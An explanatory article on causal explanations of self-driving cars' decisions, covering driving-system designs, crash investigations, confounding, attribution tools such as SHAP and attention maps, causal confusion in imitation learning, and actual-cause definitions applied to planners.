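# Causal explanations of self-driving cars' decisions

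## How a self-driving car decides, and who wants to know why

A causal explanation of a self-driving car's decision identifies what made the car brake, turn or change lane on a particular occasion. Research on such explanations draws on explainable AI, which is work on making AI systems' outputs understandable to people, and on causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from regularities. The ego vehicle is the self-driving car whose behaviour needs explaining, and its planner is the part of the driving system that chooses the manoeuvre and the path.

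The ego vehicle is following another car towards a junction when the traffic light turns red. The car ahead slows, the ego vehicle brakes, and a passenger asks why. "Because the car ahead slowed" and "because the light is red" both sound right, and the passenger may be content with either, but which one is true depends on how the ego vehicle reached its decision.

### Three designs and the records they leave

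For more than two decades, most developers built the driving system as a chain of separate modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this chain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). A perception module finds and classifies objects in the sensor data and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. A planner uses the forecasts to produce a safe and comfortable path, and a control module turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. At the junction, the perception module might output "car, 20 metres ahead, slowing" and "signal, red", and the planner would choose to stop behind the car. Engineers can log what passes from each module to the next and read it later.

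A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much such a log can reveal. A test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never predicted her path correctly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software assumed a vehicle or bicycle would travel in the same direction in the neighbouring lane, and that an unknown object would not move. Each time the label changed, the software also treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier track. An investigator can therefore trace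 the missing brake command to a wrong forecast, and that forecast to the labels.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that turns camera images and other raw data into steering and acceleration. Developers train the whole network together, usually first to imitate human drivers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and smooth driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla switched in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, dropping thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as developers of similar systems.

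Such a network leaves a record of its inputs, its outputs and many internal numbers with no agreed meaning, none of them labelled "signal, red". *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that engineers often struggle to find the source of an error in these models or to justify a decision. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) makes the stronger claim that driving networks without language offer "no principled mechanism" for inspecting their internal reasoning. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug", but that the company had found it very hard to put human values into code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

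The label "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, so an investigator can't infer from it how many parts the system has. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, trains its system end to end but keeps readable parts inside it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which the company uses to check the model's output during driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate safety layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. (Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in saying that rivals need the same.) The layer complicates the question "why did it brake?" because the driving model may have proposed stopping, or the safety layer may have overridden its proposal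 to continue.

The newest design is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and produces both written reasoning and a driving path. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model receives the images and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then generates a path of 64 points at ten points a second. Each step is conditioned on everything before it. At the junction, the text might be "slow down, because the lead vehicle is braking for the red light". The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a variant it calls a dual system, in which a language model supplies guidance and a faster driving module controls the car, so different components produce the words and the motion. 中国汽车报's *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), an article from a Chinese motor-trade newspaper, lists both vision-language-action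 and end-to-end cars among the popular new models on sale.

A written reason is one more output of the network, so researchers have to test whether it influenced the braking before the passenger and the investigator can rely on it as a record of why the car stopped. Writing a reason also takes computing time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents a smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, that generates reasoning only when needed, which saves computation in routine driving. A stop at a red light is routine, so it may well leave no written reason.

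A self-driving car also computes more than it stores. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes event data recorders, which keep a few seconds of data from before and after a crash, and another storage system that shows whether the human or the software was in control. Neither is enough to reconstruct a decision. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that a log for that purpose would ideally hold everything, but that heavy logging takes computing resources away from driving. It also mentions that some systems can save snapshots of their state and later rerun the episode from there. Such snapshots also make it possible to rerun the episode with one thing changed.

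### Who asks, and what they need

Omeiza's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), groups the possible audiences for explanations into end users, technical staff, and a third class of regulators, auditors, crash investigators and insurers. A passenger mostly wants to know whether the car has the situation under control and, over many rides, how far to trust it. An engineer wants to find and repair faults, and needs technical detail that would overwhelm the passenger. Regulators want to know whether the fleet obeys the rules and whether a behaviour will recur. A crash investigator starts from a single event, sometimes with very little evidence. Omeiza cites the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing a road alone, with no witnesses.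 Because the car's own data are then most of the evidence, an explanation that only sounds right would be worse than no explanation.

People who ask about the same event may also be looking for different causes. In Tempe, the mistaken forecasts explain why the software did not brake for the woman. But the NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, as the probable cause. Both findings can be correct, since the operator's inattention explains why nobody prevented the crash but not why the planner behaved as it did.

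A self-driving car's decision sometimes depends on more than its planner. In January 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and then drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car set off. The agency had not yet determined a probable cause, but an explanation confined to the car's software would leave out the assistant's answer, which clearly mattered.

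People use the word "explanation" to ask for three different things. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that the field has no easily reusable definition of explainability, or of how it overlaps with transparency, so the following definitions are a convention. Transparency is access to information, such as logs, code or test results. An explanation is an account of why something happened; Omeiza defines it as information, in an intelligible form, that gives a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. A justification is an argument that the outcome was right by some standard, such as the traffic code.

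A complete sensor log from the junction would be transparent but would explain nothing to the passenger. "The law requires cars to stop at a red light" would justify braking even if the planner had no access to the signal and had simply copied the car in front, which is why justifications so easily pass for explanations. The Tempe crash has a detailed explanation of why the software did not brake, but no justification.

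### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

A cause, in the sense that matters here, is something that makes a difference. Change it, let everything else run its course, and the outcome changes or becomes more or less likely. A structural causal model puts this on paper as a set of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Let S mean that the signal is red, L that the car ahead slows, and B that the ego vehicle brakes. A toy model of the junction needs two equations:

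L = S or U

B = S or L

U stands for any other reason the driver ahead might slow down, such as a pedestrian. The equations run in one direction, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left, so braking does not turn the light red.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. The notation do(L = 0) means "make the car ahead keep its speed". It replaces the equation for L with L = 0 and leaves the signal unchanged. Observing that the car ahead keeps its speed is different, because that is also evidence that the light is green. The signal is a confounder, a common cause that would make L and B correlated even if neither influenced the other.

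A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Working one out means keeping the known facts of the case (the light was red), making the change, and recomputing the rest. Counterfactuals are the usual starting point for finding an actual cause, which is an event that brought about the outcome in one particular case, rather than something that tends to cause such outcomes.

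The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these ideas in three levels. The lowest level is association, such as how often the ego vehicle brakes when the car ahead slows. This probability, P(B | L), can be estimated from records of ordinary driving. The second level is intervention, such as whether the ego vehicle will brake if someone makes the car ahead slow while the signal is green. Finding this probability, P(B | do(L = 1), S = 0), takes an experiment, a simulation or a causal model. The highest level is counterfactuals, such as whether the ego vehicle, which braked at this junction this morning, would have braked if the car ahead had not slowed. Answering that takes both a causal model and the particulars of the morning. Pearl's central claim is that information from a lower level does not, in general, settle a question on a higher one.

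In the toy model, for example, replacing the ego vehicle's equation with B = L gives a planner that ignores traffic lights and copies the car in front. The driver ahead always slows at a red light, so S never occurs without L, and the two planners brake on exactly the same occasions. No amount of recorded driving behind such a driver can distinguish them, but a counterfactual can. If the car ahead had continued through the red light, the original planner would still have braked, while the copying planner would have followed it across the junction.

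Suppose the copying car's screen had displayed "stopping for the red light". The passenger would have found this explanation plausible, meaning it sounded right. But it would not have been faithful, because a faithful explanation reflects what produced the decision, and this planner did not use the traffic light.

The case for causal explanation rests largely on examples like this. People who ask why are usually asking for a cause. Omeiza classes "why did you do X?", "why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?" as causal questions, and only "what are you doing?" as non-causal. *Cars that Explain*, an Agents Lab essay by a researcher in the field, argues that a good answer should also be selective and contrast what happened with what might have happened instead. People also need to know the causes of the car's behaviour to know what would change it. The engineer needs to know which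 part to repair, and the regulator needs to know whether the car would stop at a red light with nobody in front of it. Even a perfect correlation, like the one in the toy model, can fail to answer either question.

The essay proposes building explanations on planners whose workings people can inspect, but much of the industry has since moved away from such planners. An engineer can still test what causes an end-to-end network to brake by replaying the junction with the signal changed to green, or with the car ahead removed, and checking whether the network still brakes. This identifies causes in the scene, but not the steps inside the network that led from the scene to the braking.

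## Why a correlation can give the wrong reason

Rerunning an episode with one thing changed requires a simulator or saved snapshots. Many tools for explaining driving networks skip that step. They report which parts of the input correlate with the decision, or which parts the network weights most heavily. At the junction, such a report can fit the data very well and still be false.

Suppose the light is red half the time. The car ahead brakes with probability 0.9 on red and 0.1 on green. The ego vehicle reacts to the light alone, so its equation is now B = S. In 100 typical approaches the light is red 50 times, and the car ahead brakes on 45 of those and on 5 of the 50 green ones. The ego vehicle brakes on every red and on no green. It therefore brakes in 45 of the 50 cases in which the car ahead brakes, and in 5 of the 50 cases in which it doesn't:

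P(B | L = 1) = 0.9

P(B | L = 0) = 0.1

Now let someone tell the driver ahead by radio when to brake, without regard to the light. The light is still red half the time, so the ego vehicle still brakes half the time:

P(B | do(L = 1)) = P(B | L = 1, S = 1) × P(S = 1) + P(B | L = 1, S = 0) × P(S = 0) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The same sum for do(L = 0) also gives 0.5. Making the car ahead brake therefore doesn't change the probability that the self-driving car brakes, so the explanation "I braked because the car ahead braked" is false. More recordings would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

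Statisticians call this calculation backdoor adjustment. It weights red and green by how often they occur overall, whereas P(B | L = 1) weights them by how often they occur when the car ahead is braking. An analyst can compute it from ordinary recordings here, because this driver sometimes brakes on green and sometimes fails to brake on red. But the analyst has to know that the light is the confounder, and the log has to include the light's color.

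### How the common tools assign importance

An attention map shows how a network distributes weight over its input. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) trained a network to steer from a single front camera. The network divides each image into 200 cells and describes each cell with 64 numbers. An attention layer gives every cell a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and multiplies the cell's numbers by that weight before later layers choose the steering. Colouring the image by weight produces a heat map that a passenger can read at a glance. But a weight only measures how much information from a cell the network passes on, and the later layers may not use that information.

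A saliency map looks similar but usually comes from the network's gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Removing the car ahead is a large change, so the gradient can be a poor guide to what the self-driving car would have done on an empty road.

SHAP, a widely used software package, gives each input a number instead of a colour. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. At the junction, the planner's average output is 0.5, because it brakes on half of all approaches. On this approach the light is red, the car ahead is braking and the output is 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two inputs. It reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each input's changes over both possible orders.

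SHAP's result depends on how it fills in the inputs it has not yet revealed. The conditional version uses values that usually occur with the inputs already revealed. If it reveals the braking car first, a red light becomes 90% likely, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the car ahead is credited with 0.4. If it reveals the light first, the output is already certain and the car ahead gets no credit. The average is 0.2, so the car ahead gets two-fifths of the total credit even though the planner does not use it.

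Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, proved the general point with a simpler function and argued for a different assumption. They draw the missing inputs from their usual distribution, regardless of the revealed inputs, which amounts to an intervention on the inputs. Revealing the braking car then leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the car ahead gets a score of 0 and the light gets the full 0.5. SHAP was originally defined using the conditional version, but parts of its software used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think those parts of the software are sound and that the mistake is in the original theory.

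The interventional version has a drawback too, because it runs the network on combinations that rarely occur on the road, such as a red light with the car ahead at full speed, and the network's outputs there may be erratic. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this among the known failures of attribution methods. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, most of these methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that users rarely state.

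### Checking attention maps by masking

Kim and Canny tested which regions of their heat maps affected the steering. An attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, so theirs also highlighted trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. They scattered 500 points over the maps, most densely where attention was high, and grouped the points into clusters. They then blacked out the image region under each cluster in turn, reran the network, and kept only the regions whose removal changed the steering.

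Most of what the attention heat map highlighted was removed as spurious. The spurious share was 62% in footage from the company Comma.ai and 58% in highway footage from a Hyundai research centre. Adding attention had not made the steering less accurate.

The paper is not quite consistent about what counts as a difference. Its introduction refers to any effect on the network's output, while its method section measures a fall in accuracy against the human driver's steering. A region that pulled the steering away from the human's would count as a cause by the first standard but as spurious by the second. The test also covers only regions that received attention, so it can't find a cause that the attention map missed. Because Kim and Canny studied only steering and left out frames in which the car was almost stationary, their percentages may not apply to braking at a light.

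In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied PlanT 2.0, a newer planner that receives a list of surrounding objects instead of an image. Across more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they compared the objects that attention highlighted with those whose removal changed the planned speed or path. On a straight single-lane road with one object that mattered, attention identified it 98.3% of the time. At intersections the figure was about 85%, and where two objects mattered, attention identified fewer than half of them.

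Attention also often picked out objects that didn't matter. Even at the strictest setting, when attention picked out a single object on a straight single-lane road, that object mattered only 27.9% of the time. This may be partly due to a demanding definition, since an object counted only if it shifted the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second, or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. Attention tended to settle on the vehicle directly ahead whether or not it mattered. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from training, because PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. In one intersection scene, attention fell on a car ahead that was already leaving and missed another car that was crossing the ego vehicle's path. An explanation based on that attention map would have given the car ahead as the reason, which is the same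 mistake as in the toy junction.

### When the planner learns the wrong cause

So far the planner has been sound and only the explanation wrong, but a network that learns to drive by imitation can itself learn the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the name "causal confusion" for this problem.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives an example of a misleading correlation, using two imagined networks that learn to brake by copying a human driver. Model A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, including a lamp that comes on whenever the brake is applied. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the lamp predicts braking almost perfectly, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. Model A learns to brake when the lamp is on, and it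 fits the recordings well. On the road, however, the lamp stays off until something applies the brake, so model A doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Model B can't see the lamp, so it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives well despite having less information.

The confounder is what the driver saw and did a moment ago, which influences both the lamp and what the driver does now. If someone switched the lamp on by hand, the driver would brake no more than before. The correlation holds while the human driver is in control, but fails once the network's own actions determine what happens next.

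The lamp is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some networks an extra input that revealed the previous action, such as a small number in the corner of the game screen. Networks with and without this input predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. When the networks had to act for themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one that didn't, but it played worse.

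For driving, they pointed to results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V:

| Input to the network | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the pattern was the same as in Pong. So a good score on recorded driving can't show that a network brakes for the right reasons.

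De Haan and colleagues proposed an experiment as the remedy. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then tried different subsets, either by letting the network act and scoring the result or by asking the expert what to do. On the control tasks, letting the network act identified the true causes within tens of episodes. They tested the remedy only in these artificial settings, not in realistic driving.

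Other researchers later found the same failure in several forms. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an "inertia problem", in which a driving network that receives its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and a "copycat problem", in which a network repeats its previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to mask misleading inputs without consulting the expert, and *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds backdoor adjustment into the training of a driving network.

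Guo and colleagues mention a group that disputes this diagnosis and instead blames covariate shift, in which a network's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. They add that, whichever account is right, nobody has shown that a fix for one form of the problem works on another. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) also treats such shortcuts as an open challenge for end-to-end driving.

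Causal confusion makes faithful explanations sound strange. Suppose model A brakes near a pedestrian after a safety driver has touched the brake pedal and turned on the brake lamp. The faithful explanation is "because the brake lamp was on". It sounds absurd, but it shows the engineer exactly what to repair. The explanation "because of the pedestrian" would sound right but hide the fault.

### Where the cheaper tools are good enough

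Correlational tools remain popular for practical reasons. A network with attention already computes attention weights, so a car can display them in real time. Some versions of SHAP need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any network, including one whose supplier keeps the internals secret. By contrast, removing objects one by one requires a separate run for each object and a convincing way to erase it from the scene.

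The tools also help with debugging. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses saliency maps to check whether a steering network retrained for Australian roads responds to lane markings and road edges or to the background. If the map highlights a billboard, the billboard may be affecting the steering, and an engineer can test this by masking it and seeing whether the steering changes. *SPHINX* (2026) reports a similar test, in which masking the hottest regions of a heat map changed the steering, while masking random regions of equal size left it almost unchanged. The test covered a single sequence of 13 frames, so it is evidence that heat maps can locate causes, but it doesn't show how often they do.

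The defence therefore holds for an engineer who treats the map as a list of possible causes and tests them. It also holds for prediction while conditions stay the same, since anyone who uses the car ahead to guess whether the ego vehicle will brake will be right nine times out of ten. It fails for a passenger or crash investigator who has only the map and cannot test it. It is weakest at busy junctions, where people are perhaps most likely to want an explanation.

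### Causes in the computation and causes on the road

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real features from the values the algorithm receives. Those values cause the output by construction, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. An explanation can therefore be right about the planner's computation and wrong about events on the road, or vice versa.

The planner that copies the car in front (B = L) is again behind the driver who brakes on 90% of reds and 10% of greens. If an engineer changes only the planner's input from "red" to "green", the planner still brakes. If a road authority changes the actual signal to green, the driver ahead will probably keep going, and so will the ego vehicle. For changes to the actual signal, P(B | do(S = 1)) is 0.9 and P(B | do(S = 0)) is 0.1. "The car stopped because the light was red" is therefore true of the signal on the road,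 which affects the car through the driver ahead, but false as a description of the planner's computation.

The choice between Shapley values is partly a choice between these two claims. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version in which revealing an input means setting it in the world, so that its effects spread to whatever it influences. The table shows how three versions divide the credit of 0.5 when the light is red and the car ahead is braking:

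| Version | Planner that obeys the light | Planner that copies the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | light 0.3, car ahead 0.2 | light 0.2, car ahead 0.3 |
| Interventional, on the planner's inputs | light 0.5, car ahead 0 | light 0, car ahead 0.5 |
| Causal, on the road | light 0.5, car ahead 0 | light 0.2, car ahead 0.3 |

The conditional version assigns credit to the car ahead in the first column, even though that car has no influence of either kind there. The other two versions give different results only for the copying planner, and both are right because they measure different things.

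An explanation can also describe the car's computation correctly but be wrong about what happened on the road. If the perception module mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, "the planner braked because its input contained a pedestrian" is correct, but "the car braked because a pedestrian stepped out" is not. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that chains of causes add a further difficulty. A model may rely heavily on the time left before a collision when it predicts a lane change, even though that time may only pass on the effect of a difference in speed.

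In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested causes both in the scene and inside a driving network. They first edited a green light to red in a camera image and kept the other inputs fixed. The network's planned path changed from driving on to a full stop, so the light was a cause of the plan. They then looked for the internal features that responded to such edits, amplified them one at a time, and reran the planner. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.172. The evidence that the light affected the plan is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which internal features transmitted its effect.

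## Writing the planner down as a causal model

When engineers write a planner as explicit equations, every step from the scene to the decision is a variable with a rule for computing it, so the planner is already nearly a structural causal model. An analyst can intervene on its calculation without first working out what a neural network's internal features mean.

Prashan Madumal and colleagues took an early step in this direction in 2020 with action-influence models, which describe how an agent's actions affect its situation and rewards. They applied one to an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues object that this method needs someone to supply the causal graph in advance and learns its equations by regression while the agent trains. They instead model the calculation that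 chooses the action.

### The planning problem as equations

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of a planning problem in which actions have uncertain results. It consists of states s, actions a, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the planner can expect from there on. Two equations define the solution:

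Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In each state, the planner chooses the action with the largest Q, and these choices make up its policy.

Nashed and colleagues introduce the problem using the example of a car that has been stopped behind a truck for a long time. The passenger wonders whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass, or having a technical problem. They don't work through the example, but some invented numbers can illustrate how their method would be used to explain the stop.

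Suppose each turn of waiting costs 12 points and gives the truck a 50% chance of moving off, and that a clear road is worth 100. The truck blocks the view, so pulling out carries a 10% chance of meeting an oncoming car, which costs 400 points and ends the trip. With γ = 0.9:

Q(wait) = 0.5 × (−12 + 0.9 × 100) + 0.5 × (−12 + 0.9 × 60) = 60

Q(pass) = 0.9 × (0.9 × 100) + 0.1 × (−400) = 41

The 60 inside the first sum is the value of still being stuck next turn. It equals the sum's result because the planner would then face the same choice. Waiting is worth more than passing, so the car stays where it is.

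### Four kinds of answer

Nashed and colleagues build two causal models of such a planner. One has a variable for each state factor, a single feature of the situation such as whether the truck is stationary or blocks the view. The factors together determine the state, and the policy determines the action. Because the policy stays fixed, changing a factor shows what the same planner would have done in a different situation.

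The other model has variables for the rewards, transition probabilities and values, and its structural equations are the ones above. Changing a reward or a probability shows what a planner with different priorities or expectations would have done in the same situation.

Analysts put anything they don't want to consider as a cause into the context, the background conditions that are given in the model. Nashed and colleagues put the discount factor there. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), a longer journal version, they compare such conditions to the oxygen in a house fire, which is necessary but which nobody would normally call the cause.

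The two models give four types of explanation. With the invented numbers, the truck example comes out like this:

| Explanation by | What the analyst does | Result | Answer to the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| State factors | Clears the view, so the risk of meeting a car falls to 1% | Passing (85) beats waiting (71) | "Because the truck is stationary and blocks the view" |
| Rewards | Cuts the penalty for meeting a car from 400 to 100 | Passing (71) beats waiting (65) | "Because meeting an oncoming car would be much worse than a delay" |
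| Transitions | Cuts the truck's chance of moving off from 50% to 10% | Passing (41) beats waiting (30) | "Because the truck may well move soon" |
| Values | Ranks the possible next states by their share of the current value | Clear road 0.83, still stuck 0.5 | "Because the road should soon be clear" |

All four answers are true of this planner. The car is waiting both for the truck to move and for a chance to pass, since either would end the stop. A technical problem isn't a cause, because this car has none. The value-based answer is the least rigorous of the four. It uses a formula for influence (the probability of a next state times its value, divided by the current value) in place of a full causal test. (In a survey by Nashed and colleagues, people tended to prefer the causal explanations to those from older methods.)

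Explaining a decision by its rewards can also expose a badly written objective. Nashed and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that turned left at a fork on its way to one of four goals. When the robot lost a point for servicing, the rewards at two of the goals were causes of the turn. When it gained two points instead, only one of those rewards was still a cause, because the robot now planned to stay at a service point and keep collecting points. The result depends partly on which alternative values the analyst allows. Rewards could range only from −100 to 100, and one goal's reward was already 100, so the test could not try a higher one.

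These explanations cover the planner's choices, not their outcomes. If the car pulls out and meets another vehicle, the model can be used to explain why the car pulled out, but not why the other vehicle was there. A Markov decision process also assumes that the planner knows the current state exactly, so a reason such as "the truck is stationary" is only as reliable as the perception module. A neural network has no separate rewards or transition probabilities to change, so the method can test only its inputs. Most of what makes the method distinctive therefore can't be applied to the end-to-end systems now on the road.

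### What counts as an actual cause

The analyst starts by stating the event to explain, such as "the planner chose to wait and not to pass". The procedure then draws a causal graph from the planner's equations, arranges the graph in layers with the chosen action at the bottom, removes variables that cannot affect the event, and searches upwards one layer at a time. Causes found in one layer become the events to explain in the next.

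Layering matters because planning equations are often circular. In the truck example, the value of being stuck depends on itself. Nashed and colleagues remove this circularity by making a separate copy of each state for each future step, up to a chosen horizon. This is exact if the planner only plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and otherwise an approximation.

To decide whether a variable is a cause, the search uses a definition that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005. Let φ be the event, and let X be one or more variables whose actual value is x. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

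1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual case.
2. There is a way to divide the remaining variables into two sets, W and Z, and there are values x′ and w, such that:
   - (a) do(X = x′, W = w) makes φ false;
   - (b) φ stays true under do(X = x) even if one also sets any part of W to its values in w and holds any part of Z at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies conditions 1 and 2.

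A cause has to make a difference to the event, though perhaps only after some other things in the case have changed. Condition (b) ensures that the difference isn't due to those other changes alone, because the cause must still be enough to produce the event when some or all of them are in place. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant details. Nashed and colleagues call anything that meets the first two conditions a weak cause.

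If W is empty, condition (a) is the "but for" test from law, under which something is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. That test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the event.

### A red light and a passenger getting out

Suppose the light at the junction is red (S), and the driver ahead is stopping anyway (L) to let a passenger out. The passenger getting out is now U, the driver's other reason for slowing. Under the toy model's original equations, L = S or U and B = S or L, the ego vehicle brakes (B), so all four variables are true. If the light had been green, the car ahead would still have stopped, and the ego vehicle would still have braked. If the car ahead had kept going, the ego vehicle would have braked for the light. The but-for test therefore implies that neither the red light nor the car ahead stopping caused the braking, which can't be right.

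Under the 2005 definition, the red light and the slowing car ahead both caused the braking. To test the light, we put L in W and set it to 0, as if the car ahead had kept going. The self-driving car would then not brake if the light were green, which satisfies (a). A red light is enough for braking whether or not the car ahead slows, which satisfies (b). The same reasoning with S and L exchanged shows that the car ahead is also a cause.

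Halpern's modified definition of 2015 drops condition (b) and restricts (a). The analyst may still hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had, so the test of the light can no longer assume that the car ahead kept going. Because the car ahead did slow, a green light alone wouldn't have prevented the braking, so the red light alone isn't a cause. The slowing of the car ahead isn't a cause on its own either, for the same reason. Changing both would prevent the braking and changing only one would not, so the cause is S = 1 and L = 1 together, and each is only part of it.

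Under the 2005 definition, "because the light was red" and "because the car ahead was stopping" are each complete answers, while under the 2015 definition a complete answer mentions both. A passenger might not notice the difference, but the answer that mentions both is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what would have kept the car moving, because it would still have stopped if only one of the two had changed.

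The definitions also disagree about an ordinary red light, where the driver ahead slows only because of the signal. The light is a cause by all of these tests, since both cars would have kept moving if it had been green. The 2005 definition also counts the car ahead's slowing as a cause, because it lets us suppose the light is green and then check whether the slowing would have mattered. The 2015 definition doesn't count it, because the light must stay red, as it actually was, and the ego vehicle then brakes whatever the car ahead does.

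Modeling only the planner changes even the ordinary case. In Nashed and colleagues' state-factor model, the light and the car ahead are separate inputs with no arrow between them, so the car ahead is still slowing when the light is changed to green. If the planner brakes for either one, its braking has two sufficient causes at almost every red light it approaches behind another car. A tool that used only the but-for test would regularly find no reason for the braking.

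The journal version lets users choose between the 2001 and 2005 definitions but omits the modified one. It also ranks causes by responsibility, which is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the cause makes a difference. A but-for cause scores 1, while the red light and the stopping car each score 1/2. The software averages over many such variations, which produces a measure related to the Shapley value that gives less weight to more distant variations. In four test environments, including a simulated highway, the lists of top causes from the two definitions and from a Shapley method differed by roughly 10 to 20% on average, so the choice of definition can change what a passenger is told.

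### The cost of searching

An exact search has to try combinations of variables and of their values. For state factors, Nashed and colleagues put the worst case at about 2^(2n) × D steps, where n is the number of factors and D the number of possible states. Ten yes-or-no factors give about a billion steps, and each further factor multiplies that by eight. Searching over transition probabilities takes even more steps, because a planner with 1,000 states and five actions has up to five million of them, and each one doubles the number of possible sets of causes.

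In practice, the search usually takes less computation, since most states lead to only a few others and it can stop early. An analyst can reduce the work further by replacing many probabilities with the rule that generated them, such as a single figure for the risk of oncoming traffic, which can keep the answer exact. Limiting the size of W also saves time, but the search can then miss causes that appear only when many other things change. For values, the search can approximate the answer by keeping only the most influential future states at each step.

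Random sampling is the most practical shortcut. In tests on a simulated lunar lander, the time for an exact search rose steeply with the number of features, while the sampled version stayed fast. Nashed and colleagues proved that sampling never labels something a cause when it isn't one under the chosen definition. It can miss causes, but the chance of missing one with responsibility ρ is at most (1 − ρ)^n after n samples. For a responsibility of 0.1 and 50 samples, that is about 0.5%. A crash investigator could therefore rely on the causes in a sampled explanation, to the extent that the model is right, but the list may be incomplete.

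### Can a fixed graph describe traffic?

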